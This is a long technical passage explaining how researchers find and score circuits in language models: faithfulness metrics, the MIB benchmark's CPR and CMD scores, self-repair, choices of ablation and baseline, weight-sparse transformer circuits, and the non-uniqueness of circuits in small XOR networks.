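1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blends of two prompts, scores every edge on the original question and on each paraphrase.
3. The highest-scoring edges in each of the ten rankings form ten circuits.
4. Each circuit runs on the original question, and the one with the highest NDF wins.

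In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, winning circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3%) had an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges (0.3%) gave an NDF of about 0.4. Wu and Barez describe the main result as recovering about 60% of the model's performance on a question. This means the circuit's preference for the correct option was, on average, fairly close to the model's, not that the circuit chose the same option on 60% of questions.

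The selection step inflates these results. Wu and Barez report the same score they use to pick the best circuit, and with only one question they have no separate data to test it on. Choosing the best of several attempts seems to account for part of the result. Replacing 10% or 30% of a circuit's edges at random and keeping the best version also produced some small circuits with good scores, although paraphrasing worked better. Luck alone cannot explain the result, since the best of ten random circuits scored about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

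Different prompts also gave quite different circuits. For one indirect object identification (IOI) prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits, found using the prompt itself, five paraphrases and an average over 1,000 prompts. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. They see these edges as a common core, which is plausible, but most of each circuit depended on the wording used to find it.

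One study tested whether each circuit was necessary by removing it and running the rest of the model. The remainder scored about as badly as random circuits. This happened for every circuit-finding method in the study, including those that found poor circuits, so the test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

A test on pronouns gives better evidence that NDF is useful. Wu and Barez chose 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotyped pronoun, with an average gap of 0.542 between the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then used the circuits to find gender-related features and switched those features off. This reduced the gap by 0.063 for features from the highest-scoring circuits, compared with 0.011 for features from the lowest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring circuits therefore led to more relevant features, but switching those off still left nearly nine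 tenths of the gap.

### Scores across circuit sizes

A circuit that includes the whole model is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so a coverage figure means little without the circuit's size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, therefore scores a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. Its two measures are

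CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where f is the usual faithfulness score, Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the edges, and k runs from 0 to 1. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do well on the task. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far they are from the model in either direction, so 0 is best.

EAP-IG did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tried. Later in 2025, three teams entered new methods in a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One entry discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and it had especially strong CMD scores. The table gives CMD on the benchmark's private test questions.

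| Task and model | Random edges | EAP | EAP-IG | Edges with stable signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Easier science, Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harder science, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

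The scores near zero are less impressive than they look, because CMD gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight. Half of the score therefore depends on circuits with more than half of the model's edges. A method would still score about 0.015 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with up to 1% of the edges and all of it with 2% or more. Wu and Barez count about 1.6 million edges in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a circuit with 1% of them has about 16,000 edges, far more than anyone could read.

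*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) compares two series of circuits for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered the behaviour from the smallest sizes, while the second recovered nothing until its circuits included about 1% of the model. The second had a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the first did clearly better on a score that gives small circuits more weight (0.76 against 0.59, where higher is better).

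A different problem with CPR is that it has no upper limit. The best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small, an average of four methods, had a CPR of 2.43, so its circuits typically preferred the right name far more strongly than the model did. They presumably left out parts that push against the right name. The same entry scored 0.03 on CMD, but it must have used different circuits to do so, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 is at least 1.43 away from the perfect score of 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does.

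*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding parts with a negative effect, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. The penalty can be unfair when a circuit is still too small to include the parts that the negative ones counteract. But the full model also contains the negative parts, so a circuit that always omits them misdescribes it.

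Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's public questions in October 2026. JuntaLearner selects whole components instead of edges, and its CMD averaged about 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution, another method from 2026, averaged about 0.92, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. Methods that select whole components generally have worse CMD scores than those that select edges, because each component includes all its outgoing edges. The 0.24 therefore does not mean that results have got worse since 2025.

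Good scores on outputs do not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues checked this with a model they had trained to use a known circuit for IOI. They measured how consistently each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a variant scored 0.81. Patching every edge individually scored only 0.28, perhaps because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples.

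The multiple-choice results also cover less than they seem to, because the corrupted prompts change the letters or the order of the options. Wu and Barez point out that changing the letters mainly reveals edges that match an answer to its label. A low CMD on science questions may therefore provide little evidence about how the model uses scientific knowledge.

### Right answers and wrong ones

The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so a circuit can have a high average score even if it fails on every prompt the model gets wrong. In the test of the 26-head IOI circuit, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A rule that always chose the right name would therefore have matched the model 99.1% of the time, slightly more often than the circuit, which matched it about 98.8% of the time.

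Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in IOI circuits from three automated methods. When the rest of the model was set to its average activity, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output, whether right or wrong, so the gap did not arise simply because they looked for correct answers.

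When a model makes an error, it often prefers the wrong answer only narrowly, so a small difference between circuit and model can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions, this removed the gap in how often the circuit matched the model. A circuit with 2% of the edges matched 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of the equally close correct answers. On IOI, the gap remained for every circuit.

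The researchers could partly trace the causes of the model errors that the circuit failed to reproduce. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the 26-head circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts. The expanded circuit matched 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind matched at most 41.3% of the errors.

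Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. The added heads carried information about the object, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", and this altered the signal that normally steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with that from a matching prompt about a snack, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. The original account of the circuit gives the object no role. It describes how the model usually succeeds, so it is of limited use in explaining a particular mistake.

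### Why a decision can survive the removal of its circuit

When researchers remove a circuit, other parts of the model can take over. In IOI, for example, backup heads take over for the Name Movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation, called self-repair, when models recall facts. Removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. The paper calls this surprising because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use.

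Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text instead of a narrow task. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found self-repair in every model. It usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what was lost.

They identified two causes, neither of which requires a dedicated backup head. One is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step scales up everything that remains. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes and cancel less when it is removed.

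Self-repair can reverse the apparent importance of components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 when they patched the backups. A researcher who ranked heads this way would conclude that the backups contributed most. The researchers then repeated the test while holding various sets of later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate. The average effect was then 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

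Holding later components fixed does not always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues fixed all the later heads during their circuit search, they found worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, they found circuits that were more specific to the task but less faithful and less necessary.

The best circuit for reproducing a behaviour may also differ from the best one for removing it, so a single "share of the behaviour" cannot describe both. Matryoshka Attribution searches for circuits that work alone, while JuntaLearner searches for circuits whose removal does damage. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits were more faithful than those from JuntaLearner's standard version in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve.

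### What "because of X" can mean

Suppose one attention head contributes 1.5 of the 2.0 logit difference on the Lyon prompt. A backup head is inactive, but if the first head is removed, the backup replaces 70% of the lost contribution, or 1.05.

| Test | Logit difference | Decision | Apparent share due to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the head's direct contribution | 2.0 | yes | 75% |
| Remove the head and let the backup respond | 1.55 | yes | 22.5% |
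| Remove the head and keep the backup inactive | 0.5 | yes | 75% |

"The model answered yes because of this head" is true if it means that the head contributed most to the answer, but false if it means that the model would have answered no without the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

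A high faithfulness score supports only a third claim, that the circuit is sufficient for the answer under the conditions of the test.

The direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on something in the prompt, such as an applicant's postcode, is to change the postcode and run the whole model again. This doesn't require a circuit. A circuit can help explain how the postcode affected the answer, but removing the parts of the model that carry the postcode is a poor substitute for changing the prompt, because other parts may compensate for the loss (self-repair) and hide the effect.

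## Why does the faithfulness score depend on how it is measured?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers disable the rest of the model. For example, the 26-head circuit for the two-name task (IOI) in GPT-2 small scored 87% in Wang and colleagues' test and 95.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way of corrupting a prompt could change the conclusions of a patching experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) then re-tested several published circuits and found that seemingly minor changes in method could change a score substantially, in one case to well over 100%.

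### Six choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | What it changes in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features | How precisely the circuit locates the behaviour |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Whether the claim is about parts, connections or complete routes |
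| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, the value on another prompt | Which information counts as part of the task |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Whether the claim includes where in the prompt each part acts |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Whether the behaviour survives damage or can be brought back |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Whether the test changes the proposed explanation or its surroundings |

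Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one component receives. A node test of the IOI circuit therefore keeps every connection among the 26 heads, including any that the published diagram omits. Testing whole paths is stricter still, but Miller and colleagues left path tests out because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

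Direction and set combine to give four experiments.

| Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | New values from | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | The circuit | Clean prompt | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Everything outside the circuit | Clean prompt | The behaviour stays absent |

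Researchers have used two experiments as evidence that a circuit is sufficient. They either damage everything outside the circuit in a clean run and check whether the behaviour remains, or restore the circuit's components in a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns. These experiments are not equivalent, because the restored components in the second can send clean information through connections outside the circuit, while in the first the information can travel only through the circuit.

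### The 87% score re-tested

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit's faithfulness at 87% because its average logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the model's 3.56. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages, and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they claimed it acts. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages from ordinary IOI sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, would have preserved the information about that repetition. They averaged each sentence template separately to keep the grammar intact.

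Miller and colleagues changed these details and measured the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use values from individual prompts instead of averages | Lower, although for edges the difference could be due to chance |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
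| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Test only "John and Mary … John" | Higher than for "Mary and John … John" |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The edge result is the most troubling because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, and this test matches that description best. The isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the parts outside a circuit, taken together, reduce the preference for the answer, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes about its own circuits.

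Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Testing edges instead of nodes can also lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. It tested the edges that its search had selected for every type of input. Keeping only these edges gave an accuracy between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, while keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved gave between 51% and 99%. The gap was largest in the biggest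 model, at 85 percentage points. On IOI, the edge test instead raised the score, but so far past 100% that the circuit again looked less like the full model.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually report one percentage for many prompts, and there are two ways to calculate it. Suppose they test a circuit on two prompts.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's share |
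|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.5 | 125% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%, which suggests that the circuit is missing a third of the behaviour. Averaging the percentages instead gives 125%, which suggests that it overshoots by a quarter.

Averaging the logit differences before dividing, which gives 67%, puts more weight on prompts where the model has a strong preference. Here the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. Averaging the per-prompt ratios, which gives 125%, weights every prompt equally but becomes unstable when the model is nearly undecided. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.0, that prompt alone scores 10,000%, which may explain the extreme values on IOI. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, as do Arora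 and colleagues in their work on neurons. This is more stable, but the score barely reflects how faithful the circuit is on close decisions.

Both methods let errors cancel. If the model's difference is 2.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 4.0 on the other, both methods give 100%, although the circuit is off by 2.0 on each prompt. Normalized deviation faithfulness, which counts overshooting as an error, would be zero on both prompts if the corrupted difference were zero.

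### Subtracting a baseline

Many studies also subtract the output of a corrupted run before calculating the percentage. In the Lyon example, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.5, against the model's 2.0, scores 75% without the subtraction. If the corrupted run has a difference of −2.0, subtracting it gives

(1.5 − (−2.0)) / (2.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 / 4.0 = 87.5%

The same circuit can score differently because the two scales set 0% at different points. A circuit with no preference between the two answers scores 0% on the first scale and 50% on the second, where 0% means the circuit gives the corrupted prompt's answer.

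Hanna and colleagues subtract the baseline so that they can compare tasks whose measures have different ranges. The subtraction also gives an empty circuit a score of 0% when researchers patch. With an empty circuit, they patch every part of the model with activity from the corrupted prompt, so the output is that of the corrupted run, here −2.0. Without the subtraction, that output would score −100%.

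The baseline should match the ablation. In a hypothetical example, a circuit contributes 1.5 to the logit difference for "Is Lyon in France?" and the rest of the model contributes 0.5. For "Is Lyon in Spain?", the contributions are −1.5 and −0.5, so each averages zero over the two prompts.

| Rest of the model | Circuit alone | Baseline subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 1.5 | 0 (everything averaged) | 75% |
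| Values from the Spain prompt | 1.0 | −2.0 (everything patched) | 75% |
| Averages | 1.5 | −2.0 (corrupted run) | 87.5% |

With matching baselines, both ablations give 75%, which is the circuit's true share of the total. The 87.5% comes from replacing the rest of the model with averages but subtracting the baseline for patching. The same mismatch occurs in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, which subtracts the corrupted run's output whether it patches the rest of the model or replaces it with zeros or averages. Matching the baseline removes the discrepancy only when contributions simply add up, which they often do not in a real model.

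### Zeros, averages and other prompts

Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything the component contributes, while replacing it with its average or patching in its output from another prompt keeps what is constant across prompts. Hanna and colleagues expected averaging and patching to give similar results, but the results sometimes differ.

One reason is that values patched in from a corrupted prompt can push the circuit towards that prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they patched everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit was never right, because those values pushed it towards the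 other athlete's sport. The original work on this circuit aimed only to find where the model recalls the sport, so this result does not refute it, but the score alone would look like complete failure.

Averages can disrupt a model more than patching does. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added more edges to the core circuit in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points if they patched the rest of the model, 14.1 if they replaced it with averages and 0.4 if they used zeros. They had also used patching to search for the edges, so the search selected edges that work under those conditions. With zeros, accuracy in the larger models was too close to chance to show which edges were useful.

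Replacing heads with zeros can also favour the wrong parts of a model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared circuits with other sets of heads, including one labelled "Near-zero". When all the other heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were replaced with zeros, the Near-zero heads kept more of the model's accuracy than the circuit did for several languages. But removing the Near-zero heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the zeros may have silenced heads that interfered with the answer, or that the model had other ways to produce it.

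Sometimes the choice of ablation values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that its ranking of heads for IOI in GPT-2 small was stable under zeros, averages, values from other prompts and random noise. When several ablations agree, the result is less likely to be a side effect of any one of them.

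### When the true circuit changes with the ablation

In most models, nobody knows the true circuit, so a disagreement between two ablations could mean that one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr models. These are tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a program, so every step of their computation is known in advance.

One of these models outputs, at each position in a sequence, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has an edge from the input to an attention head, and the head uses only the position of each token from this edge.

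When an edge carries information about the first token's position, patching it with its value from another prompt leaves that information unchanged, because the first token is in first position on every prompt. The model still works, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the model, so the edge has to be included. The smallest circuit that reproduces the program's output therefore depends on how the edge's value is replaced, even though the program is the same.

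The choice of ablation had affected an earlier comparison, in which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on this model and on one that reverses a sequence. They defined the true circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the search methods used patching or an approximation to it, and appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under patching, and adapted the other two methods to test edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

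Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the measure. For IOI, they recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it should explain only the choice between names. The choice of prompts to average over also matters, because averages over IOI-like sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, while averages over general text would mostly remove it.

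A faithfulness score that depends on the ablation is still well defined if the ablation is specified. In the Tracr model, the disputed edge has a known function. Patching tests whether the model needs the edge to tell one sequence from another, and replacing its value with zero tests whether the model needs the edge at all. Both questions have definite answers. Similarly, a drug can have one effect compared with a placebo and another compared with an existing treatment, and both results are meaningful if the trial names the comparison. "This circuit recovers 87% of the preference for the right name, with the sentence structure held constant" is more precise and easier to refute than "this circuit explains 87% of the behaviour".

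This defence does not cover every choice. A larger sample of sentences gives a better estimate of the same average, so a score that rises with the sample size was partly noise. Some choices also have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test edges, and those who specify token positions should test at those positions. Researchers who state their method may also have tried several and reported the one with the best score.

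### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a single test, but they now specify their tests in more detail. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues pairs every prompt with fixed corrupted versions, patches everything outside the circuit, and subtracts the output of an empty circuit. Mueller and colleagues accept that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name in the first place.

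A fixed test makes methods easier to compare, but it favours methods that search in the same way as the test measures. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching (EAP) on IOI in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement value. The table gives each version's distance from the full model (CMD, where 0 is best) and its score for ranking the true edges in their model with a known circuit (where 1 is perfect).

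| Replacement value in the search | Distance from GPT-2 small | Ranking of known edges |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Constant trained to do the least harm | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Searching with corrupted prompts gave by far the best score on the test that also used them, as Mueller and colleagues expected, but it was slightly worse at finding the known edges. This suggests that much of the advantage on GPT-2 small came from using corrupted prompts in both the search and the test. The comparison is not decisive, because it involves two different models and only one search method.

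Outside the benchmark, averages are common. Arora and colleagues replace everything outside a circuit of neurons with averages and subtract the result of averaging the whole model, so their baseline matches their ablation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses averages over 500 examples and accounts for token positions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that averages give much more complete circuits than patching does. It also acknowledges that averages are a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and that meeting even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder.

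Researchers increasingly repeat their tests with a second ablation. Li and Subramani use zeros for their main results and averages as a check, while *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* does the reverse. CircuitKIT reports results for several ablations separately. It keeps negative scores, which mean the circuit did worse than the corrupted run, and marks a score as invalid when the clean and corrupted outputs are almost equal. Some studies also report a separate measure of what happens when they remove the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this measure "kill" and scale it so that 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as patching all the components they consider.

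Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested eight replacement rules and reported the worst result. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, and measured how the number of Bs affected the model's preference between two words. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they searched for a small set of heads whose removal would eliminate at least 85% of this effect. Under the least favourable rule, removal eliminated between 52% and 81%, depending on the ordering. The heads mattered under every rule, but they did not meet the 85% target under all eight rules for any ordering.

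## Can a circuit reproduce a decision without being how the model makes it?

Yes. A search that rewards small circuits for giving the right answer can assemble parts of a model into a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. The clearest case comes from weight-sparse transformers, small language models that OpenAI researchers designed to have readable circuits. A replication found circuits in these models that reached the right answer through steps the full model didn't take. Work on even smaller networks, where researchers can check every possible circuit, suggests more generally that many different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

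### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the numbers that connect one part of a network to another) to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually keeping fewer until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

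Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the fewest nodes that could still do it, and fixed every other node at its average activity. Each node was a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge was a single nonzero weight. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^(−0.15) = 0.86). At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

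The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark and another classifies it as single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the circuit, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the error in the full model.

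However, the pruning method has the weakness that it trains the mask to give right answers and stay small, but not to agree with the full model. Earlier work on image recognition showed that masks could find subnetworks that did well even in networks with random weights, so a circuit found this way may reach the right answers differently from the full model.

### A replication with pronouns and question marks

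A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them to find circuits for three decisions: "he" or "she" after a name, "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and "?" or "." at the end of a sentence. The main result held for the pronouns, where the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, but only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for punctuation. The circuits looked readable, but four checks suggested that they were unfaithful.

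One check used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real "he" or "she" task. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit. But if pruning can find a compact circuit even for a nonsense task, finding one for a real decision is weak evidence about how the model makes it.

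Another check compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends from the end of the prompt to the name. The "he" or "she" circuit keeps this head but none of the parts that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining parts respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It therefore omits the model's step of locating the name.

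Some nodes also behave differently when the rest of the model is removed. In one circuit for choosing "him" or "her", a node's activity at the last word depends on the gender of the first name, but in the full model it doesn't. In a punctuation circuit, a node separates questions from other sentences, which it does not do in the full model. A researcher who labelled these nodes by watching only the circuit would be wrong about what they do in the full model.

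The last check used new prompts. In "him" or "her" sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be a pronoun referring to Leo. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer.

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
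| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | **her** |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | **him** |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the names differed in gender and 81% of the time when they didn't, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits almost always failed on same-gender prompts, though all of them would have passed a test on the kind of prompt used to find them.

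The replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although a task as simple as choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures therefore don't prove that OpenAI's own circuits are wrong.

### Amplified signals and cancelled parts

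Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a single head, and it can also make a pruned circuit look stronger than it is. Pruning removes most of what is in the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales up what remains.

In an invented version of the Lyon example, 20 components each write 0.1 towards "yes". The logit difference is 10 times the total they write, divided by the size of the stream.

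| | Written towards "yes" | Divisor | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Two components alone | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Two components, original divisor | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The two components supplied a tenth of the decision but appear to explain all of it. When the replication kept the normalisation divisors at the full model's values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so holding the divisors constant doesn't solve the whole problem.

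A circuit can also score well because the parts outside it cancel. Suppose four components contribute +3.0, −3.0, +1.5 and +0.5 to the logit difference. A circuit made of only the last two gives the same total as all four, +2.0, even though it omits the two largest contributions.

| What the researcher removes | Logit difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | yes |
| Both large components | 2.0 | yes |
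| Only the +3.0 component | −1.0 | no |
| Only the −3.0 component | 5.0 | yes |

The circuit gets a perfect score because the test removes both large components at once, and their effects cancel on this prompt. Leaving them out would be harmless if they always cancelled, but if one depends on the city and the other on the country, they may not cancel on the next prompt. A search through thousands of components has many chances to find combinations that cancel on the prompts it uses.

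### Many explanations of one small network

Even a circuit that matches the model perfectly may be one of many that do. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

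A program can compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, in several ways. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and they aren't both 1. Or it can check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

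The programs differ only in their intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for such steps in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

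They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate programs and searching the network for places that could hold the programs' intermediate steps. They tested these placements with interchange interventions, which swap in activity from another input. Both programs passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements, so even testing intermediate steps did not single out one explanation.

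As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to a single interpretation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

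### Telling the candidates apart

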